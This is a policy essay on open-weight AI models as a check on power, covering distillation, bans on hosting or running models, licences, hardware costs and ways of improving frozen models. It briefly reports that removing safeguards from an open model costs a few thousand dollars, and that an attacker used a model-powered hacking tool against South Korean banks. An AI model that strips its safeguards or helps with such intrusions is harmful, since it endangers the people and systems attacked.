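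Zuckerberg defends distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Distillation helps trailing developers catch up, which is consistent with his view that safety comes from a balance of power. Meta has a commercial interest in weakening OpenAI and Anthropic, but it now also sells access to closed models, which its rivals could distil.

Fedasiuk doesn't share Zuckerberg's broader view, but he also opposes a ban on distillation. He says the government couldn't enforce one, because every AI developer uses distillation and any customer can turn a model's answers into training data. If American companies somehow made all their models impossible to distil, he argues, it would protect two or three frontier developers and hurt all the others. He wants Washington to punish the use of false identities and organised fraud instead.

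The developers that would gain the most from tighter limits are among those asking for them. Anthropic supports export controls on chips, and Chhabra describes a lead of 12 to 18 months as something the United States has missed out on. Someone worried about a dominant AI company, or about a president who controls one, would see that lead as the danger. Anthropic could sincerely want more time for safety and still end up with more power than others can check.

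Hansen answers that American companies could use a longer lead to slow down and test their models more thoroughly. Representative George Whitesides, the other sponsor of the October bill, also says each month gained is a month to build safeguards. If companies used the time this way, that would be a good reason to accept a weaker check for a while. But FDD Action's summary of H.R. 8283 doesn't mention any duty to do so, and a company could instead use its lead to build the next model sooner.

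Protecting investment doesn't require a permanent restriction on distillation. Closed developers could let anyone train on the outputs of models that they replaced a year ago, much as patents expire. They would keep most of the commercial benefit of their newest work, and open developers could legally distill fairly good models. This wouldn't satisfy people who worry mainly about misuse, because a year-old model may already be good enough at hacking that other models could learn the skill from its outputs.

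## Laws against hosting or running open models

Even if releasers keep publishing strong models, a government can forbid people to host or run them. A ban doesn't erase the copies people have already downloaded, but anyone who uses them may lose a contract, be fined or go to prison. How much a ban weakens open models as a check on power depends on whom it binds, since an election authority can't defy it as easily as a student with a desktop computer can.

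### Government agencies, contractors and infrastructure

Most bans so far apply to a government's own computers. In early 2025 Texas barred DeepSeek from state-issued devices, and Australia barred it from government systems. The American defence act for 2026 forbids the Pentagon to use or acquire AI from DeepSeek or from China generally. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), contractors may not use such AI either, but the Secretary of Defense can grant waivers case by case, such as for scientific research. The law firm Freshfields notes that the act also covers work for intelligence agencies and that contractors must investigate who developed and owns the AI they use.

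Rules about suppliers are easy to avoid when the product is a free download. Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026) reports that the Pentagon can no longer contract directly with Alibaba, one of 188 companies the Pentagon links to the Chinese military, though Alibaba denies any military ties. But a company can download Alibaba's Qwen models without signing a contract with Alibaba, so only a rule about the models themselves can stop the company from using them.

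The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill from June 2025, would extend the restrictions to all federal agencies. MeriTalk reported that agencies would need approval from Congress and the White House budget office to use AI from companies like DeepSeek. The government would publish a list of forbidden systems, with exceptions for uses such as research and counterterrorism, and a company could get off the list by showing it was free of foreign influence (Washington Times, 2025). It is unclear whether any of this has become law.

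Bans on official use are the easiest to justify, because a government may choose its own software. But they also affect some of the institutions that most need open models as a check on power. State and local officials run American elections, so a state ban on Chinese models on official computers also applies to election offices. Those offices could still use Amazon's Ergo, which was nearly three months behind Moonshot's best open model in early December.

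On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees proposed wider limits. One of the 12 recommendations in their report is to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The American government has classed election systems as critical infrastructure since 2017, so this ban could also apply to companies that make voting machines.

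The chairs cited Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor, as examples of private companies that rely on Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on a service provider's machines in the United States. One assistant running there handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation that any of the three had broken the law. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), the United States still had no general ban on Chinese open models in mid-October.

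### Companies that host or supply models

A government that wants to stop ordinary people from using a model can start with the companies that distribute it. The United States did this with the video app TikTok. A 2024 law forbade app stores and hosting companies to distribute or support the app while its Chinese owner kept control. Companies that broke the law faced penalties of up to $5,000 per user, but the users themselves faced none. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

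Congress could write a similar law for open models. Hugging Face would have to remove the files, and cloud companies would have to stop offering hosted copies. A newspaper with its own copy and machines could keep using the model, but one that relied on a hosting company would lose access at once.

The Entity List would be a poor tool for keeping Americans from using Chinese open models, because it restricts what they may supply to a listed company and does not generally stop them from downloading what the company publishes. Z.ai had been on the list for eighteen months when Hugging Face used its GLM-5.2 model to defend itself. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) nonetheless relays a report that the Commerce Department considered listing several Chinese developers, and describes this as effectively blocking American access to their technology. The administration was also considering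 purchasing rules and security warnings, which could persuade cautious companies to drop Chinese models without forbidding anything.

The European Union's AI Act puts most of its duties on the company that supplies a model. As Constantin reported, it exempts open-source general-purpose models from part of Article 53 unless they carry "systemic risk". The exemption mainly removes duties to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model.

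The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training takes roughly six operations for each active weight and each token of text. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active weights, so it would reach the threshold at about 16 trillion tokens:

6 × 104 billion × 16 trillion ≈ 10²⁵.

Moonshot trained the smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so Kimi K3 is probably near or above the threshold. The exemption therefore tends to stop applying once open models are strong enough to matter as a check on power. Kimi K3 may not qualify anyway, because its licence requires large hosts to negotiate with Moonshot first.

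A model that loses the exemption does not become illegal, but its supplier has to test it for serious risks, reduce those risks and report incidents. The European Commission can also order the supplier to withdraw it from the market. A releaser that finds these duties too much trouble can exclude Europeans in its licence, as Meta did with Llama 4. A German newspaper could still download the file but would have no right to use it.

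### People running a model on their own machines

Senator Josh Hawley's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, a bill from January 2025, is the proposal that comes closest to banning private use in the United States. It would prohibit imports of AI technology developed in China, starting 180 days after it became law. According to 404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek*, someone who knowingly downloaded a Chinese model could face up to 20 years in prison, a fine of $1 million or both. TechInformed reports that companies could face fines of $100 million.

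PolicySoup lists the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025 as still in committee. Like the distillation bill, it lapses in early January unless Congress passes it first.

The bill's import clause bans bringing the technology into the country but doesn't mention running a copy already there. Someone who downloaded Qwen before the deadline would probably not violate the clause by using the model afterwards. Someone who copied it later from an American server might not be importing anything either. But the bill also restricts research and development involving Chinese organisations, and a prosecutor might try to apply this to post-training a Chinese model. Because of that risk, a careful lawyer would probably tell a newspaper to delete its copy.

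It is unclear whether any country forbids people to run a downloaded model at home. The EU's AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties it places on users. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public and exempt organisations that use the technology only internally. Italy and South Korea both acted against DeepSeek's app in early 2025 because of how DeepSeek handled users' data, but a model running offline sends DeepSeek no data.

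### Where a ban is easiest to enforce

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that governments can still apply export controls at a few chokepoints after a developer has published a model's weights. Governments can enforce bans on use the same way, if officials can find a place that many users depend on and that is hard to hide.

| Whom the rule binds | Example | Status in early December 2026 | How officials could find violations |
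|---|---|---|---|
| Defence agencies and contractors | Ban in the 2026 defence act | Law | Software inventories, audits, false-declaration cases |
| State and national officials | Texas and Australian bans on DeepSeek | Imposed in 2025 | Scans of official devices |
| Infrastructure operators | House chairs' proposal | Recommended in November | Inspections, lists of the models in each product |
| Suppliers in the EU | AI Act | Law | Public model pages, documents from the supplier |
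| Individuals and companies in the US | Hawley's import ban | In committee | Download records, searches, informants |

Hosts are the easiest target for a ban because they advertise the models they offer, keep records of paying customers, and have offices and bank accounts that a court can reach. Most would probably comply on the day a ban took effect.

A model that needs a server cluster is also fairly easy to find, because few companies sell the machines and running them takes a lot of power and cooling. An organisation that owns a cluster could hide which model it is running, but inspectors would know where to look. They could also require data centres to report their customers.

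Officials would find it much harder to trace models inside products. In the report published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the two House chairs warn that people can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other software without disclosing its origin. They want an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models in a product. Honest companies would then know what they were buying, but a dishonest supplier could leave a Chinese model off the list. An inspector who compared files would find no match, because post-training changes the weights.

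A model that fits on a desktop computer is very hard to find by technical means alone. It can run offline from an encrypted disk, on a machine that looks like a gaming PC. Download records might identify the first people who got it, but not those who copied it from a friend. Blocking download sites wouldn't stop people from sharing files directly. In 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone put it on a file-sharing network.

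### Who keeps the check after a ban?

Suppose the president who lost the election bans running AI models without a licence and gives licences only to loyal ministries. Thousands of people and organisations already have the weights of strong open models. Those copies will still exist, and the police will never find most of them.

Companies would be the first to stop running open models. Cloud and hosting firms would switch them off to protect their executives and their other business. Lawyers for large companies with their own machines would tell them to do the same. Everyone who rented access would lose it, including institutions that had saved a copy of the weights but had no machines of their own to run them on.

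The election authority and the courts might disagree with the decree and still obey it. Their technicians are public employees who could lose their jobs, and auditors can inspect their networks. If the authority secretly used a banned model to show that the president's hackers had altered the vote count, the president could have the staff who ran it arrested and call the evidence illegal. The authority needs the public to believe its findings, so even a small breach of the law could hurt it more than the model helped.

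Unlike the others, a court can suspend the decree, and it could do so without using AI. But this might take weeks, and the president's licensed models could be attacking the election network the whole time.

Newspapers have somewhat more freedom. Some already publish secret documents at legal risk, and a newspaper could ask a partner in another country to run the model and send back the results. Still, editors would be giving the president a legal pretext to raid the office and seize computers containing the names of sources. An opposition party that broke the decree could similarly lose its registration just before a new election.

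Large institutions also find it hard to keep a secret. If k people know about the banned model and each independently reports it with probability p, the chance that someone does is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each person who knows about a banned model has a 2% chance of exposing its use (an invented figure), a newspaper where 50 people know has a 64% chance of exposure, and a group of three friends has a 6% chance. A ban can therefore stop a newspaper from using a model even when the police cannot detect the model.

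People willing to break the law could keep using models that fit on their own machines. They could search leaked documents, check whether a recording was forged and look for flaws in widely used software. If they published a fix anonymously, an election authority could install it without running the model that found it. But they could not search the authority's network for intruders unless an official let them in, and that official would also be breaking the law.

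People who defied a ban would find it easier to use the models for attacking the president's systems than for lawful defence, because attackers enter networks without permission. A ban therefore suppresses lawful defence more than illegal attack. The models might still deter the president a little, but as weapons held by a few unknown people whom no court or editor restrains. Many who support open models as a check on power would not want this kind of check.

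A presidential decree against hosting or running open models works only if enough people enforce it. Hosting firms have to switch off machines, prosecutors have to bring cases and judges have to approve searches. A legislature could make it easier for them to refuse by passing an exemption, in ordinary times, that lets courts, election authorities and the press run any model to defend their systems. The president could ignore the exemption, but would then be ordering officials to break a clear law.

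Existing bans could make the decree less necessary. If a state had barred Chinese models from its offices years earlier, the election authority might have no suitable model and no staff who knew how to use one. The damage would be small if the authority had learned to use a strong American open model instead, but large if it had gone without or relied on a closed service the president could shut down.

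### The case for restrictions

Supporters of restrictions point to attacks that have already happened. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House chairs cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. They also say that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model costs only a few thousand dollars in computing.

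A ban on running the model would hardly have deterred the South Korean attacker, who was already committing serious crimes. Rules for hosts could do more if an attacker needs a model too large for a desktop. Hosts could check who their customers are and cut off those who use a model for break-ins. This would preserve access for newspapers and courts, but it would also create a list of everyone who rents a powerful model, and that list would be very useful to the president in the example.

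In their other main argument, about dependence, the chairs compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone companies kept buying because it was cheap and worked. A congressional committee warned about the equipment in 2012, and Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs think that models could be even harder to trace than the equipment and that replacing one can take months. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Smalley that companies and utilities will always ignore security problems to save money up front.

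The comparison with network equipment is only partly right. A company that has downloaded Qwen can keep running it if Alibaba goes bankrupt or Beijing forbids further exports, whereas network equipment needs spare parts and repairs from its maker. The company does depend on Alibaba for new versions, and the chairs are right that this could become a problem, since Chinese licences are getting stricter and Beijing has considered limiting foreign access. But a ban meant to protect American users from losing new versions later would cut them off from those versions immediately. It makes sense only if they have an alternative, or if the models are dangerous for other reasons, such as hidden behaviour.

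Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has never advocated banning open-weight models, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good", according to SiliconANGLE. He wants safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed. But the newsletter Law4Startups lists Anthropic among companies that have supported potential bans on foreign open models. How much required testing differs from a ban depends on the tests. A testing rule would in effect ban the models an election authority most needs if it blocked the release of models that were good at finding software flaws.

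### Objections from competitors and from free-speech lawyers

Fedasiuk describes Washington as split between people who want Chinese models out of American infrastructure and software developers who rely on them. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face sided with the developers by signing an open letter against broad restrictions on open-weight models. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, also urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models, arguing that they lower costs across the economy (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

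These companies have their own interests, since Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models and many software companies would have to pay more for closed ones. But their argument about competition also matters to whether open models can check concentrated power. If a ban meant to reduce dependence on China stopped American companies from using Chinese open models, closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would lose some of their cheapest competitors and might grow more dominant, leaving users more dependent on two or three American companies.

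The House chairs themselves found that the United States lacked an open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market wanted. Amazon's release of Ergo eleven days later weakens that finding, but Ergo is one model from one company. The chairs' report also recommends building American open models. Congress was already considering a bill in September to promote such models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). If Congress supported American open models before restricting Chinese ones, the restrictions would do much less damage to open models' role as a check on power.

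Hawley's bill drew stronger criticism because it went much further. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology called it "a broad attack on the very idea of scientific dialogue" with China. Gupta and Reddie (2025) warned in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill could weaken the American technical lead it was meant to protect.

Free-speech law may protect using a model more than distributing it. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are instructions to a machine and generally don't count as speech. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also argue against protecting weights. But Rozenshtein adds that stopping people from using a model may violate their rights. He compares this to a ban on selling a video game, which would be unconstitutional even though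 the game's machine code is not itself protected.

If he is right, a government could order hosts to remove a model's files, which is the easiest kind of ban to enforce, and have a fair chance of winning in court. A law against running the model at home would be hard to enforce and constitutionally doubtful, so a president with good lawyers would target the hosts instead.

Rozenshtein thinks a right to use AI would seldom require access to weights, because most people use closed models or open ones hosted in the cloud. This is true in ordinary times, but not in the election example, where the president can pressure the few companies that provide those services, and a copy on the newspaper's own machine may be the only one still running.

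*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for the courts to settle these questions. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, has asked which cases would best show that using frontier AI is protected expression, and who besides the AI companies could bring them. A newspaper that used an open model to examine documents for a story would be a good plaintiff. It would have to sue before an emergency, while judges were still free to rule against the government.

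## What already released weights can do after new releases stop

If every strong releaser stopped today, nobody would publish a successor to Kimi K3.1 Pro, Ergo or Muse Spark Open. People who have these models could still run them where the law allows and keep improving their own copies. The models' value as a check on power would then depend on who could run them and how soon the leading actor's progress made them obsolete.

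### Copies and licences

Copies are easy to keep. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so they fit on one ordinary hard drive. A newspaper with a gigabit connection could download them in about three and a half hours. It could then compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with other holders' hashes.

Publicly hosted weights may not stay available. Meta offers Muse Spark Open for download through Amazon, Google, Hugging Face and Microsoft, and Unsloth has put a converted copy, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, on Hugging Face. All these sites belong to American companies, so one American order could take down every copy on them. An election authority that waited until new releases stopped before downloading the model might find it no longer available there.

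The weights also need software to run. Muse Spark Open works with several open-source programs, including vLLM and llama.cpp, and with chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia. Someone who has the weights can save a working version of one of these programs with them, and doesn't have to rely on a single chipmaker for replacement machines.

Whether a company can withdraw a licence depends on the wording. The copyright grant in the Apache 2.0 licence is expressly perpetual and irrevocable, though users lose the patent rights it gives them if they sue anyone claiming that the software infringes a patent. The MIT licence has no expiry date and no clause allowing the developer to revoke it, but it isn't expressly irrevocable either. In some legal systems an owner may withdraw a licence that nobody paid for, although a court might refuse to enforce the withdrawal against people who had relied on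 the licence. A developer would also have to show that it owns a copyright in the weights, which is uncertain because no person wrote them.

The licence for *Kimi K3*, much like the MIT licence, has no termination clause and no clause making it irrevocable. Moonshot can set stricter terms for its next model without changing the terms of the last one. Willison recalls that in July 2025 the licence for Kimi K2 added only one condition to the MIT licence, requiring very large commercial users to display the model's name. People who hold K2 still have it on those terms.

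Meta has kept more power over some of its older models. The *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets Meta end the licence of anyone who breaks any term, and that person must then delete the model. The licence also ends automatically if the holder sues anyone claiming that Llama or its outputs infringe the holder's intellectual property. A newspaper that sued Meta for training Llama on its articles would therefore lose its right to use Llama. Muse Spark Open has a separate licence, which may treat termination differently.

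Nvidia goes further in its open model licence, which is perpetual but revocable in some circumstances. The company may update the terms to comply with legal and regulatory requirements, and holders must then accept the new terms or stop using the model. A government could therefore restrict the use of copies people downloaded years ago by changing the rules Nvidia has to follow.

A licensor still has to find a private copy and go to court over it, so these clauses threaten hosting firms most. On the day Kimi K3 was released, seven providers offered it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. But Moonshot requires hosts to sign a separate agreement once their corporate group's revenue passes $20 million in a year. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls this threshold "comically low" because almost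 every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

### What it costs to run them

Running Kimi K3 is much harder than storing it. The model uses only 16 of its 896 groups of weights for each token, but nobody can predict which 16, so a fast system has to keep all of them in memory.

The prices below for Kimi K3 come from *How to run Kimi K3 locally*, a guide by the hosting company Featherless. They exclude electricity, cooling and the engineer who maintains the machines. The compressed version stores the weights less precisely, which makes the model noticeably worse at long chains of reasoning.

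| Model | Size of the weights | Hardware | Price to buy | Price to rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, full version | 1.56 TB | Two servers, each with eight Nvidia H200 chips | about $740,000 | $35,000 to $50,000 a month |
| Kimi K3, compressed | 861 GB | One such server | about $370,000 | about $25,000 a month |
| Muse Spark Open | up to 1 TB | Two Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each | probably over $20,000 | – |

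Apple had not announced a price for the 512 GB Mac Studio when MacRumors wrote in *M5 Max vs M5 Ultra* that it expected the machine to start well above $10,000. Four 256 GB machines would provide as much memory as two 512 GB machines and cost about $38,000 at the prices Notebookcheck reported, but Meta describes only the two-machine setup.

Featherless sells access to Kimi K3, so it has a reason to make home-built systems look expensive. People who accept slow output can manage with less hardware. MacStories' *The Potential of M6 and M5 Ultra for Local AI on macOS* describes someone who ran Kimi K3 on a single machine at no more than three tokens a second. The smaller GLM-5.2 reached 17 tokens a second on an older Mac Studio.

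Speed is limited by how fast the machine can read its memory:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token.

Kimi K3 reads about 52 GB of weights for each token. Ordinary server memory delivers around 576 GB a second, so a server running the model from that memory can't produce more than about 11 tokens a second, and in practice it produces far fewer. At three tokens a second, an answer that takes 20,000 tokens of reasoning arrives after almost two hours. That is fast enough for a reporter who leaves the machine to read leaked files overnight, but too slow for an election authority tracking an intruder who moves through its network in minutes.

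A large newspaper, a supreme court or a university could therefore afford a strong frozen model, and a local paper could perhaps afford Muse Spark Open. More people will be able to run these models as hardware gets cheaper, which is one way the check could spread after new releases stop.

### A closed service can stop overnight

People with their own copies of a model's weights can keep using it when the developer cuts off access. The clearest example of such a cutoff came in June 2026, when an export-control order made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon, three days after the models' release, and Anthropic switched them off the same day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

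Europe did lose access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the suspension also covered users in the United States, contrary to the French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The US government had lifted the restrictions by 1 July, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that users got both models back that day, though Mythos 5 was still limited to selected organisations. Older Claude models such as Opus 4.8 worked throughout the suspension.

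Foreign governments still had no say. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The same article lists the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among the bodies that lost Mythos, but says ENISA had been negotiating for access a few days earlier, so it may not have had access yet. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, writes that some people had already called this American power a "kill switch".

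Fable 5 also returned with a new filter that blocked the technique behind the government's concern. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter would block harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Someone who had downloaded an open-weight model would have kept the same model, with the same behaviour, throughout. But it would have been weaker than Fable 5, and probably no better than Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's customers could still use. The advantage of a downloaded copy would be much greater if a government shut down all closed models, or only those of its opponents.

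### Improving a frozen model

Meta's models suggest that holders of released weights could still improve them. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) says that Muse Spark Open shares its base model with the stronger, closed Muse Spark 1.3. The difference apparently comes from post-training, which holders can also do, using free software that supports fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Muse Spark Open. However, they lack Meta's data, staff and computing power.

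Most of the public measurements below are from 2025 and used models far smaller than Kimi K3, because researchers can afford to experiment on small models. The gains would probably be smaller on today's strongest open models, because their makers have already used the same methods heavily.

**Fine-tuning** means training a model further on examples of good work. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 worked solutions. Its score on a mathematics competition with 30 problems rose from 26.7% to 50%. The training took seven GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), which would cost about $30 at the rental price Featherless gives for an H200. Training on all 59,000 solutions they had collected took 394 GPU-hours, and the resulting model solved only one more problem than the model trained on 1,000. The first few examples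 seem to bring out abilities that the model already has, and further examples of the same kind add little.

The solutions in *s1* came from a closed Google model, but a later version used the open DeepSeek-R1. Open models could also serve as teachers after a halt, and Lambert suggests that they may be easier to distil from because people can modify them. Someone with the weights could use Kimi K3.1 Pro to teach GLM-5.3 something that Kimi does better. But there would be no new open models to distil from, so this would mostly spread the skills of the best existing ones to the others.

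**Reinforcement learning** can make a model better than the models it learned from. In 2025, the research group Agentica and the company Together AI used it to train Qwen3-32B into DeepSWE, a model that repairs software. The model's success rate on a standard set of real bugs rose from 23% to 42%. The training ran on 64 GPUs for six days, about 9,200 GPU-hours, which would cost around $40,000 at the same rental price.

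Khatri, Madaan and colleagues studied how such gains level off in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. They found that a model's success rate R follows an S-shaped curve as the computing power C increases:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B).

R₀ is the rate at the start, A is the ceiling, B sets how steep the curve is, and M is the computing power that yields half of the possible gain. If B is 1, using M yields half of the gain, twice as much yields two-thirds, and four times as much yields four-fifths. A better training method can raise the ceiling, but using more computing power with the old method can't. Frozen models could therefore keep improving as long as researchers published better methods, though the leading actor could use those methods too.

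**More computation per answer** can improve results without further training. The holder lets the model think for longer, or has it try a task many times and keeps the best result. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues gave an open DeepSeek model a set of software bugs. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each, and 56% when only one of 250 attempts had to succeed. The improvement takes up to 250 times as much computation.

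The method works well where a test can identify the successful attempt, as is often the case in software repair. Without such a test, the holder has to choose by majority vote or ask another model to judge, and Brown and colleagues found that results from these approaches stop improving after a few hundred attempts. The limit may be further off in hacking. AISI found in early 2026 that agents got up to 59% further through simulated attacks when it raised their budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and it saw no sign of a plateau. But the leading actor would benefit most from the method because it has far more chips.

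**Better tools** let a model search for information or run code. Moonshot reported in November 2025 that its open Kimi K2 Thinking scored 23.9% on a very hard general exam without tools and 44.9% with them. The extra searches and tokens cost money, but the weights stayed the same. When Moonshot then ran eight attempts in parallel and combined them, the score rose only to 51%. Tools stop helping when the model lacks the reasoning ability a question requires, and search can't find unpublished information.

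The software around a model can matter as much as its test scores. In tests by Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.5 gave users a better experience because Anthropic had worked harder on the software that lets the model act. Programmers could keep improving such software for Kimi K3 for years. For an election authority, this is probably the cheapest way to improve a frozen model, which it could connect to its own server logs and network maps.

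**Continued pretraining** means carrying on with the first broad stage of training, usually on text from one field. In 2025, Cisco gave Meta's Llama 3.1 8B about five billion more tokens of text on computer security. The resulting model, Foundation-Sec-8B, scored three to nine points higher on security tests and about two points lower on a test of general knowledge. By the usual rule of six operations per weight and token, this took

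6 × 8 billion × 5 billion = 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations,

or less than $1,000 worth of rented computing. Preparing the text surely cost more. The gains flatten when good new text on the subject runs out, and the losses elsewhere can grow if the holder keeps going.

Retraining all of Kimi K3 in this way would be much more expensive. Training commonly needs around 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the software stores extra numbers for every weight it adjusts. For 2.8 trillion weights, that is about 45 terabytes, which would take nearly 320 H200 chips that rent for a total of about $33,000 a day. A holder can avoid most of this cost by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones. This is usually enough to teach a new format or a narrow skill, but it works less well for a large body of new knowledge.

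The gains from these methods don't simply add together, since several of them may fix the same weakness. The methods also do less to help a model catch up with a rival than to improve the model itself, because tools and longer thinking may improve the leading actor's model as much as they improve Kimi K3.

### An illustration of the loss of value

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough way to see how quickly a frozen model falls behind. This example is illustrative. It assumes that the best open model starts 7 points behind the leading actor and that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, close to the pace that scaling01 estimated for OpenAI. If holders recover u points through their own improvements, the gap after t years is

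gap = 7 + 14t − u.

After 18 months the gap is 28 points, or 23 if the holders have recovered 5 points. If the frontier rises twice as fast, the gap is 49 points, or 44 with the same recovery.

The index's formula can convert these gaps into success rates. The table shows how often the frozen model would succeed at a task that the leading actor's model completes half the time, such as getting past a particular defence. The slope in the formula varies between benchmarks, and the table uses an invented value of 0.1.

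| Situation | Gap | Frozen model's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| On the day of the halt | 7 points | 33% |
| After 18 months, frontier rising 14 points a year | 28 points | 5.7% |
| The same, with 5 points recovered | 23 points | 9.1% |
| After 18 months, frontier rising 28 points a year | 49 points | 0.7% |
| The same, with 5 points recovered | 44 points | 1.2% |

A gain of five points makes little difference here. It equals about four months of progress at the slower pace and two months at the faster one, and the holders get it only once, while the frontier rises every year. To keep the gap at 7 points, they would have to gain another 14 points each year without a new base model.

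By contrast, a frozen model's success rate stays the same on a task whose difficulty doesn't change. If the task is 10 points easier than the model's level, the model succeeds 73% of the time both on the day of the halt and 18 months later, however far the frontier has moved. Recovering 5 points would raise this to 82%. The same improvements therefore help much more with some uses than with others.

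### Which uses age slowly

A frozen model keeps its value when a task's difficulty depends on the facts of the task, but loses it when the difficulty depends on an opponent with a newer model.

Checking documents mostly belongs with the slow uses. After the disputed election, a newspaper might compare the tally sheets from 10,000 polling stations with the official totals. An already released model can read the sheets and add up the votes as well as before, even if the president has a better model. The same is true of finding the relevant pages in a large leak, or comparing a new decree with the constitution.

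A frozen model also remains useful for private work, such as transcribing and translating an interview with a source who would be in danger if identified. The newspaper can do this on an offline computer. Anthropic, by contrast, said in June that it keeps customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable, so that it can investigate misuse. The interview's privacy depends on where the model runs, so a better model in the presidential palace doesn't reduce it.

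Knowledge of existing software flaws also goes out of date slowly. Anthropic examined the flaws that had led to the June order and found that Moonshot's open Kimi K2.7 could identify the same ones as Fable 5. Kimi K2.7 could also produce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, as could every other model Anthropic tested. Anthropic was arguing that the order had been unnecessary, and the flaws were minor, so this doesn't show that Kimi K2.7 matches Fable 5 in general. But much of the routine work of keeping a server safe consists of fixing flaws like these, and a model that can fix them today will still be able to in 2028.

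Released weights lose value fastest in defence against new kinds of AI-driven attack, because what the defender has to recognise depends on the attacker's model. They lose value in research races for a similar reason. Suppose the president's laboratory and a university are both looking for a way to break a widely used form of encryption. The university's frozen model would be as good at research as before, but the university would gain little by finding the method a year later, because the president's hackers would already have read the messages.

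### Cases that are hard to sort

Unlike ordinary document checking, detecting forged recordings gets harder as forgers' tools improve. A frozen model that can spot today's fakes by their small errors may miss those of a generator released a year later. It would do better with evidence that the forger can't control, such as whether the speaker was in another city that day. A newspaper that relies on the model should therefore expect checks against outside records to stay useful after its ability to spot such errors has quickly declined.

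A frozen model can repair known flaws as well as ever, but newer models may let attackers exploit a flaw within an hour of its publication. The election authority would then have to install every repair almost immediately. Stronger models will also discover more flaws, and a slow machine may not keep up with them. So a frozen model's usefulness for repairs probably declines slowly only where somebody can take the server offline until the repair is ready.

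Searching one's own software for unknown flaws loses value slowly after releases stop, because each repair lasts. The leading actor's model will always find some flaws that the frozen one misses. But if the authority uses Kimi K3.1 Pro to remove every flaw that the model can find, the president's hackers must rely on the harder-to-find flaws that remain, even if the authority never runs the model again. The benefit shrinks as programmers add new code, so an authority that rarely changes its software will keep the benefit longest.

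Private communication is harder to classify than private document work. Two judges can use a frozen model to translate their messages without telling any company what they wrote. If the president uses a newer model to break into their phones, the president can read the messages before the judges encrypt them. The frozen model still translates the messages, but using it no longer keeps them private.

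Released weights also lose some value over time, even without an opponent. A model last updated in December 2026 will lack information about the laws, officials and programming tools of 2029. Search tools and continued pretraining can supply most of that information, so this is more a maintenance burden than a loss of the check on power.

### Could a fixed ability be enough?

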